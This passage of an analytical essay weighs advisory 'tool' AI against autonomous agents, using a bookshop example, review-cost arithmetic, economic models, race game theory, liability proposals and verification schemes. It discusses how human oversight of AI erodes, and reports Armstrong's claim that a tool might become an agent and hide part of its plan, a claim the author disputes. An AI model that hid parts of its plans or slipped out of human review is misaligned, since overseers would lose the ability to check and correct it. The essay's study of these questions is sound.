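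Several readers of the essay disagreed. One argued that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent that carries on afterwards, just as Google Maps doesn't send a driver bound for Tunbridge Wells to Timbuktu. Armstrong replied that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. He was right, since the bookshop's AI could print its ranking and switch itself off without changing which plan came first. Another reader objected that the systems in the argument were too vaguely defined to learn anything from, and that developers would probably build future tools by improving earlier ones that hadn't behaved this way. Armstrong accepted that he had only a toy example and that the question was how far it generalised.

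He also claims that the tool would be "motivated" to become an agent and might hide this part of its plan. The ranking doesn't support this. Hourly pricing comes first because it would earn more, and a system with no preference between the plans would rank them in the same order. The tool would need an aim of its own to have a reason to hide part of its plan.

The more ordinary danger is that the plan openly describes the change and the owner accepts it for the extra five points of profit. She could ask only for plans in which a person sets every price. That would exclude hourly automatic pricing, but not a plan in which she asks the AI every hour and types in whatever it recommends.

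### Retraining on results

Gwern gives YouTube as an example of a company replacing a tool with an agent. YouTube's recommendation system once predicted which video a viewer would watch next. YouTube later upgraded it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards recommendations for their later effects. Viewers would still have seen a list of suggested videos after the change.

The bookshop's supplier could retrain the model on which orders led to sales, as the traffic planner's supplier did with journey times. The owner could still stop the model from placing orders by deleting her script, but its written advice might now be slanted towards sales too, and only the developer could change what it had learned.

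Scripts also give developers a reason to retrain their models. A model trained only for conversation makes frequent mistakes when it has to act, and one bad command can ruin every step after it. Rewarding the model for finishing whole tasks helps, and every loop users run is a source of such tasks. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The companies discuss this openly. *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) reports on an interview with the head of Google DeepMind about moving the Gemini models beyond answering questions to completing tasks.

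### How the early forecasts did

OpenAI gave outside programmers access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. The model could only continue a text, but within weeks somebody had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it work on its own. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 purely as an adviser. By the following spring, it was adding plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. By then, a hobby project called AutoGPT had also put GPT-4 into a loop much like the bookshop's. AutoGPT attracted enormous attention but usually lost track of its task. In 2024, developers put more effort into training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through long problems, and Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor.

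Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI means an AI with general abilities like a person's. This was a rather good forecast of the early 2020s, when the most capable general systems displayed text and left the rest to people. He also pointed out that a programmer could easily replace the instruction to execute a plan with one to display it. The reverse change is just as easy, and users wanted it, which helps to explain why his forecast didn't stay accurate.

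A sympathetic commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* had already found that the more precisely he defined a tool, the less he could believe that almost all powerful AIs of the near future would be tools.

Gwern predicted in 2016 that agents would "systematically be preferred over Tool AIs unless they're considerably worse." Until about 2023 agents were considerably worse, and people mostly used chatbots. As agents improved, programmers adopted them first. Gwern was right about the direction, but the prediction had no dates and would have been hard to prove wrong. Gwern also expected agency and intelligence to grow together, whereas language models acquired broad knowledge from predicting text several years before they could act reliably. In 2023, some people took this gap as evidence against the whole argument, a conclusion that now looks premature.

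*LLMs as a planning overhang* draws a different lesson from the gap. It describes tool-like language models as a store of planning ability that agents can use as soon as they exist. Since people will build agents anyway, it suggests that it might be safer to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that the first influential agents have less planning ability to draw on. The description fits what happened quite well, but the advice is harder to accept because it would bring the dangerous systems forward in the hope that they would be weaker.

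### What fifteen minutes of review costs

Suppose the bookshop also has an AI that improves its website. Each change takes the AI 45 minutes to make and a programmer 15 minutes to review. Now suppose the AI becomes 100 times faster while the programmer reads at the same speed.

| | AI work | Review | Total | Speed compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with review | 45 min | 15 min | 60 min | 1 |
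| Today, without review | 45 min | none | 45 min | 1.3 |
| Faster AI, with review | 0.45 min | 15 min | 15.45 min | 3.9 |
| Faster AI, without review | 0.45 min | none | 0.45 min | 133 |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Gwern uses to argue that people will drop out of the loop. If the AI becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

60 / (45/s + 15)

times faster, and this can never exceed 4, however large s is. Today the shop would gain a third by skipping review. With the faster AI it would work 34 times as fast, so the temptation to skip review grows even if the reviewer is as good as ever.

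Hiring more programmers would help, but the AI would finish a change every 27 seconds, so the shop would need 34 people reading constantly to keep up. A cheaper option is to review one change in 20, which cuts the average review time to 45 seconds per change and makes the process 50 times faster than today. This can be a good compromise if the programmer reads every change to the payment page and hardly any to the fonts.

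The calculation also assumes that the shop always has more useful changes to make and that no other step is slow. If the owner wants only three changes a day, she has no use for 133 times the speed. If each change has to run for a week before anyone can tell whether customers like it, 15 minutes of review adds about 0.15% to that week.

### When a check is worth the wait

Review still pays when the errors it catches would cost more than the delay. In symbols, the condition is

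p × d × L > C,

where p is the chance that a change contains a serious error, d is the share of such errors that the programmer catches, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and C is the cost of the review, including the delay.

Say 2% of changes would break the shop's checkout, the programmer catches 60% of them, and a broken checkout loses $10,000 in sales. Each review then saves $120 on average, so it is well worth doing if it takes $25 of the programmer's time.

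A better AI might break the checkout only once in 1,000 changes. The review then saves an average of $6, which no longer covers its cost. But if the error could expose customers' card details and cost $1 million, the same review saves an average of $600, even with the better AI.

A faster AI also makes review more expensive. While the programmer reads one change, the AI could have made another 33. If each of those were worth $5 to the shop, the review would cost $190 instead of $25, and even the $120 saving would no longer justify it. Review therefore lasts longest where errors are rare but ruinous, provided that the person who decides whether to keep it bears the loss. If stolen card details mostly hurt the customers, the owner may drop a check that is worth keeping.

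Practice can also make the reviewer worse. Gwern notes that as people come to trust a tool, they check its answers less and lose the skill to check them, as drivers do when they follow GPS. If the programmer's catch rate fell from 60% to 10%, the average saving would fall from $120 to $20. A shop could then correctly conclude that its reviews were a waste of money, but only because its reviewers had stopped reading carefully.

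### Do people make the answers better?

Reviewers also reject good work. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's wrong answers but spoils 4% of its right ones. The reviewer raises accuracy to 86.8% if the AI is right 80% of the time, but lowers it to 93.7% if the AI is right 95% of the time. The reviewer stops helping when the AI's accuracy passes about 93%, which is d / (d + f), where d is the share of wrong answers corrected and f is the share of right answers spoiled.

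Advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help, seems to have passed the point where human choices during the game help much. According to Gwern's history of the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were letting the program do most of the playing and winning by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. But chess is an extreme case, because programs can practise against themselves without limit and nobody disputes who won.

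Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the pattern more widely in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by slightly less than a quarter of a standard deviation (an effect size of −0.23). The teams did better than people working alone, so the AI was helping the people more than they were helping it.

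The losses came in tasks that required a decision, such as whether an image was real. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, the average effect was positive, but there were too few experiments to rule out zero effect.

The result of combining people with AI also depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached only 69%. People can tell when to overrule an AI if they are good at the task, as they were with the birds, but not if they do barely better than chance, as they did with the reviews.

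This is a problem for advisory AI, which leaves the decision to a person and is most valuable where the AI knows more. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), a trial too recent for the meta-analysis, found much the same with a chatbot. In the trial, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, only slightly more than the 74% of those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

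People may add more by directing an AI than by checking its answers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model read the transcripts and rated how well each user understood the task. Novices reached verified success (backed by hard evidence such as passing tests) in 15% of their sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices still succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. These figures compare sessions of similar kind and value, and they show that knowledgeable users help more than novices do. The study had no group in which Claude worked alone, so it does not show whether Claude does better with a person than without one.

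All these studies also score answers against a known standard. When neighbours decide whether to close their street to cars, or officials choose between a cheaper vaccine plant and a faster one, the answer depends partly on what they want. Even if an AI could predict their choice more accurately than they could explain it, they would still have good reason to make it themselves.

### Two imagined economies

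*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, estimates what a whole economy might gain from agents between 2025 and 2045. It models two extremes, a "Tool World" in which AI only assists people and an "Agent World" in which AI can replace them and firms can add AI workers by buying more computers.

Output in Tool World is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65,

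where K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. In Agent World it is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65,

where N is the number of AI workers and each does the work of ω people. If there were as many AI workers as people, equally productive, output would immediately be 57% higher (2^0.65 = 1.57). Technology improves through research, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. Agents can work as researchers too, so they also speed up the growth of A.

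Nobody knows the true values of most of the inputs, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with random values from wide ranges. In these runs, an AI worker does the work of one to ten people, and an AI researcher produces as many ideas as one to 20 human researchers. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computing hardware. The price of that hardware falls 15% each year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive.

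| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the runs, by roughly 0.1 points, when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. The results depend most on how many AI workers a given amount of hardware can support.

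The report's summaries put Agent World's output in 2045 at three times, 3.6 times or nearly four times Tool World's, while the detailed results give 3.55. All of these are averages, and a few explosive runs, some with outputs orders of magnitude higher, pull them up. If each economy grew at its median rate for 20 years, Agent World's would end up only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's, and even at the mean rates it would be 2.1 times as large. The typical result is therefore a much richer economy, but well short of four times the size.

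Agent World also starts with large advantages. The model assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, and that nobody loses time or output in the transition. It also limits Tool World's growth by the number of people available to work and have ideas. Sytsma acknowledges this and calls the resulting gap unsurprising.

The tools in the model are also weak. They raise output only by helping researchers, so a chatbot that let every accountant work twice as fast would add nothing unless it led to new ideas. An adviser that tripled a scientist's output would fall outside the range of inputs. The 3.8 points are therefore a poor estimate of what people would give up by choosing a very capable predictor or a set of bounded services over an agent.

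Another of the report's findings is weaker evidence against compromise than it seems. Economies in which agents make up less than a quarter of researchers grow only slightly faster than Tool World, and most of the gain appears when agents make up over 90%. But the runs with the most AI researchers also happened to have cheap, productive agents, so they don't show what a single economy would gain by raising the share from 25% to 90%.

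Sytsma estimates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 output to make up for its slower growth, depending on how much people dislike risk. The higher figure corresponds to a 23% increase in Tool World's output over the whole period. By the same formula, a chance of about one in ten that agents would wipe out all output until 2045 would cancel their advantage, even for the least cautious planner in the report. However, bringing forward by one year the date when agents can copy themselves is worth about 60% of a year's output. That gain could tempt developers to hurry, though the estimate assumes that hurrying does not make the agents less safe.

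### How far people had stepped back by 2026

In Claude Code sessions, Claude's role falls somewhere between an adviser and a fully independent agent. Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of the execution decisions, which concern how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction, sometimes more than 100. It took about 16 actions at a time when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions.

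In most of these sessions, then, people commissioned a piece of work and looked at the result, acting more like clients than reviewers. The figures probably overstate people's overall involvement, because they leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity.

People were also letting Claude work alone for longer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the longest stretches of independent work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was fairly steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic attributes it partly to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. The company describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, people could keep giving models more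 autonomy even if the models stopped improving.

Agents were also starting to spread beyond programming. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions over the seven months that Anthropic studied. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how the company let outside groups analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, including some with its ordinary chatbot. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. Delegating a task does not necessarily mean losing control of it, because somebody who delegates the first draft of a contract may still read every line before signing it.

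At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* also reports that agents and developers working together completed one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Under Amdahl's law, a sixfold gain is possible only if the steps that didn't get faster took no more than a sixth of the original time. Either review was a small part of that project, or people found ways to do it faster.

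AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities at the company were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from giving AI more independence.

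The bookshop's figures suggest how AI could write most of a company's code without making the company much faster. With an AI that works 100 times faster, the shop would speed up its work by a factor of 3.9 if it reviewed every change, 4.3 if it reviewed 90% of them, 7.5 if it reviewed half, and 50 if it reviewed one in 20. Most of the gain comes from removing the last few checks, which are likely to be the ones people had the best reasons to keep.

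## When developers would keep to advisory designs under competition

A company that keeps those checks can lose customers to one that drops them, and the developers who supply these companies face similar pressure. Suppose two developers share a market, and each must choose whether to sell advisers or agents. The table shows what one developer earns, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival sells advisers | Rival sells agents |
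|---|---|---|
| Sell advisers | 5 | 1 |
| Sell agents | 8 | 3 |

The developer earns more by selling agents, whatever the rival does. Its profit rises from 5 to 8 if the rival sells advisers, and from 1 to 3 if the rival sells agents. The rival faces the same figures, so both sell agents and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had sold advisers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading AI companies' debate about slowing down in the same terms.

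Now suppose a regulator fines developers for selling agents. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If this is above 3, a developer earns more by selling advisers, whatever its rival does. If it is below 2, nothing changes. Between 2 and 3, exactly one developer sells agents, and whoever moves first gets that market. With a penalty of 2.5, for example, a lone agent-seller earns 5.5, more than the 5 it would earn if both sold advisers. Its rival would then earn 0.5 by also selling agents, but 1 by staying with advisers.

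Developers may also restrain each other if they expect to compete for years. Suppose each threatens to sell agents forever once the other does. A developer that sells agents first then earns 8 in the first year and 3 in every later year, instead of 5 every year. Restraint pays if a developer values a given profit next year at least 60% as much as the same profit this year. The threat is useless if the first good agent gives its maker a permanent lead.

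The game changes again if a developer that sells agents while its rival sells advisers has to bear the cost of accidents. Suppose this cuts its profit from 8 to 4 and leaves the other figures unchanged. Each developer now does best by matching its rival's choice, so both selling advisers and both selling agents are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the developers trust each other. A developer does better with advisers only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to choose them too. An expected penalty of 1 for selling agents would lower that threshold to one-third, though it is far too small to end the original dilemma.

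### As much safety as the lead allows

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a similar race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team gives up some of its capability for safety, and the team with the most capability left wins. The winner's level of safety, s, is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 is just as happy for a rival to win safely, while a team with e = 1 considers that as bad as a disaster.

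Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. If a safe victory is worth 1, overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can maintain complete safety.

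Later models add features much like the penalty and the accident costs. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that hurts only them. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers may discover that a developer has been unsafe and refuse its products. Developers in this model divide the market in proportion to their speed, so one that is twice as fast as its rival gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. If precautions cost nothing, a one-in-four chance of discovery would cancel that advantage.

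*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a race game responded to their opponent's last move and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A pact between developers may therefore be most likely to break down when one of them starts to fall behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies to find out which pressures matter most. Each gains by finishing first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The race starts with AI that automates the engineering of AI models and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power the companies put into research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The model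 takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are illustrative.

In Gan's model, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90% of the gap in risk if it comes before making each company bear the full danger, and 65% when averaged over both orders. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. The companies in the model choose a speed, not a design, but these results suggest that safety spending alone would do little to remove the temptation to sell agents.

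### An agent built around an honest predictor

Developers would not need penalties or trust to keep to a safe design if it sold as well as an ordinary agent. In April 2026, Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he had put too much emphasis on predictors that don't act, since the world was demanding agents. He now wants to build agents out of the predictor. A scaffold would query it for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal and also meet a safety goal, then use those probabilities to choose an action.

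Suppose such an agent has to ship a machine abroad. One route has a 92% chance of arriving on time but a 2% chance of serious harm, and another has an 85% chance of arriving on time and a 0.1% chance of harm. If the agent must keep the chance of harm below 0.5%, it takes the safer route, and the customer may hardly notice the difference. But if a project has ten steps like this, an agent without the limit has a 43% chance of completing them all on time, compared with 20% for the cautious one. So whether the design can compete depends heavily on how often the limit rules out the action most likely to succeed.

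This approach gives up one kind of stability to protect the other. People would be using an agent, but the trained network inside it would still have no aims if the training worked as intended. The bound on dangerous Predictors doesn't cover such an agent, but Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics could give similar guarantees for one if the training were modified.

Critics think it will come too late and cost too much. According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists (Be Giant's figure is slightly higher) and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. A full-scale model would cost billions. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is about 2,300 times what LawZero had raised, though Anthropic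 won't spend all of it on training.

Genewein and colleagues report that better chips and algorithms make a given level of ability about 4.5 times cheaper to reach each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today might cost about $50 million in two years. But they also report that the computing power used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, so by then the leaders would be using 16 times as much as today. LawZero could plausibly afford to match an old model but not the newest ones. That might be enough for a monitor that checks other companies' agents, the use Bengio expects first, but a weak monitor could miss harms that the agent itself predicts.

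The design therefore needs a large company or a government to adopt it. Wiblin doubted that it was more capable than existing methods, because if it were, the companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand it, since he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had. A leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to the project would fall behind if the project failed. Wiblin suggested that a company already far behind might take that risk, and Bengio thought this plausible, but neither named one.

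In the two-developer game, a developer selling a plain adviser earns 1 when its rival sells ordinary agents. An agent built around a predictor would have to earn the developer more than 3 to be worth selling instead of an ordinary agent. Nobody has built such an agent well enough to test whether it would.

### Who pays for an agent's accidents

Lawmakers could make ordinary agents less profitable instead. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes special rules for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot can be general and intelligent without being autonomous. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties, or that people can reliably control.

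Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they took reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems could claim a safe harbour, under which they would pay only if they were at fault. One safe harbour covers "passive" AI, which can do very little without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification".

That last condition covers the bookshop owner's script, because a chatbot that becomes a capable agent when someone runs it in a loop would not count as passive, whatever its developer calls it. But a very capable Predictor might fail the test for the same reason, since Bengio proposes turning it into an agent by asking it about actions. Its developer would then have to show that the system was safe and controllable, or claim one of the other safe harbours.

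Aguirre would also make liability joint and several, so that victims could recover the whole loss from any of the developers responsible. This matters when both developers sell agents and nobody can tell how much each contributed to an accident. If that uncertainty lets both avoid paying, selling agents remains the best response to a rival that sells them. If each agent-seller has an expected liability of 4, a lone seller earns 4 and two sellers lose 1 each, so selling advisers is more profitable whether or not the rival sells agents.

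Liability works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its agents have a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Aguirre's proposal partly deals with this by making executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and by letting judges halt dangerous projects.

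He also proposes limits on computing power, initially 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Governments would prohibit anything larger until countries agreed to raise the limits. The limits would apply to advisers as well as agents, so they would also stop a very large Scientist AI.

### What current bills and codes restrict

None of the main American proposals of late 2026 appears to limit agency itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to Aguirre's approach, because it would make developers liable for their models'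 unintended actions against third parties. That liability would probably affect developers of agents more than developers of advisers, but a developer could still build any agent whose risks it was willing to pay for.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is weaker. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because it doesn't reduce what each company gains by going faster.

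Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes a narrower restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law that stops companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days. The law would restrict what a model may do, whatever its general ability, but only temporarily and in one field. Anthropic's support for regulation also has limits. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

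Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above autonomy and above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. These are rules for agents, since a system that only answers questions has few tasks to abandon. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

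A law that limited agency would need a workable definition of it. The law could, for example, require a person to approve every payment or every change to a live computer system. Regulators could check compliance with such a rule more easily than with a ban on "goals", but it would govern how people use a model without restricting the goals the model had learned.

### Checking that a model only advises

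Countries face the same dilemma as companies. A country that kept to advisory AI would give up whatever part of Sytsma's 3.8 percentage points of extra annual growth turned out to be real, and it might fear for its security. Bengio suggested to Wiblin that countries sign a treaty to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. If the treaty also required them to build only advisers, countries would need some way to check how the others trained and used their AI.

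Special features in AI chips could help inspectors check how a model was trained. Aguirre describes "attested training", in which the chips produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing power used to train a model. Inspectors could then confirm that the code contained no reward for results in the world. But proof of one run without such a reward would not show whether the developer had picked that Predictor because its published forecasts were successful. Inspectors would also need records of the discarded runs and the reasons for the choice.

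Later retraining is harder to catch. Suppose a developer trains an honest adviser with 10²⁶ operations, then secretly retrains it with 1% as many, rewarding it for results. The second run takes 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold. His accounting rules add the original training to the total, so the retrained model would still be subject to the law. But inspectors would have to find a run a hundred times smaller than the first.

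Checking how a model is used is harder still, because it does the same computation whether a person reads its answer or a script carries it out. Chips can prove roughly where they are. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a chip that returns a signed message within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres away. Chips can also count the operations they perform and stop when a licence runs out. Neither method shows what happens to the answer, which could even be sent to a script in another country. Inspectors would have to see the software connected to the model as well as the chips.

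The harder violations are to detect, the larger the penalties must be. If selling agents brings an extra 3 units and inspectors catch a tenth of violators, the fine must exceed 30. If they catch nine-tenths, a fine of 3.4 is enough. Negotiators therefore have good reason to limit computing power, which they can measure, even though their real concern is agency. But such limits become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing power needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for leading models, a training run a hundredth of the size would reach the same ability after five years.

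Human inspectors could find things that a chip can't detect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic has committed to this. The evaluators could read training code and ask engineers why they had kept one model over another. A government would probably find it much harder to let a rival country's inspectors do this in its most important laboratories.

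The number of countries matters too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries. Aguirre replies that only a handful of companies make the necessary chips, so a treaty could work through them. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and agreements between states, though less so about domestic regulation. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

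### Making the prize smaller

Drexler hopes that abundance will make racing less attractive. The two-developer game shows how this could happen even if people's attitude to risk doesn't change, because those with more to lose have more reason to be careful. Suppose AI creates so much wealth that every figure in the table rises by 100. A lone agent-seller still gains 3, earning 108 instead of 105. But if its agents might also destroy everything it has, a risk of about 3% is now enough to cancel the gain, compared with 37.5% in the original game.

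The argument is weaker when developers compete for rank, because only one company can lead the market and only one country can have the strongest army, however rich everyone becomes. The argument also requires developers to believe in advance that the wealth will arrive and that they will get a share of it if they hold back.

A windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any exceptional profit, could make the last of these expectations more credible. Suppose a lone agent-seller must give its rival 80% of everything it earns above 5. It keeps 5.6, and the rival ends up with 3.4. The rival now has no reason to switch to agents, since that would earn it only 3, but going first still earns slightly more than restraint. A share large enough to remove the fear of being left behind can therefore be too small to remove the profit from getting ahead. In *Racing to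 the Precipice*, a team that shared in its rival's success would have lower enmity, so the leader could take more safety precautions.

Gan finds that openness could remove the competition between companies. In the model, if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Publishing would also help anyone who wanted to turn an adviser into an agent.

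### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic builds agents and had no plan to switch to advisers, but the delay gives some idea of how much restraint one company is willing to exercise alone. ABC News reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have punished it, although a one-day price change can have many causes.

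Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This fits the race model, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

The delay may postpone dangerous AI only slightly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as two to three days, but notes that the project's model probably underestimates the effect a little. The delay stops one training run, while the company's other research continues. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for later stages of training. Another pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities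 to safety.

As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. Lifland gives medians for two earlier milestones, assuming that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

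| Wait | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland) | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

The gains are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near a cliff, and Anthropic's 14 days to slowing to 85.

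Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international agreement. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both positions imply that one company can't hold back for long if its rivals don't. Similarly, in Gan's model, rivals slow only partway when one company alone adopts the cautious pace.

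### Does competition breed agents?

Even if most developers preferred advisers, the few that preferred agents might grow faster and gradually take over the market. Dan Hendrycks makes a similar argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, some inheritance, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and keep those that succeed. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that act with less human oversight, and eventually systems that behave selfishly.

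Selection of this kind can be slow. Suppose agents have 10% of the market, their sales grow 15% a year, sales of advisers grow 5% a year, and no customer switches between the two. Agents would take about 24 years to reach half the market, or about six years if their sales grew 50% a year. A tax or liability rule that equalized the growth rates would stop agents from gaining market share.

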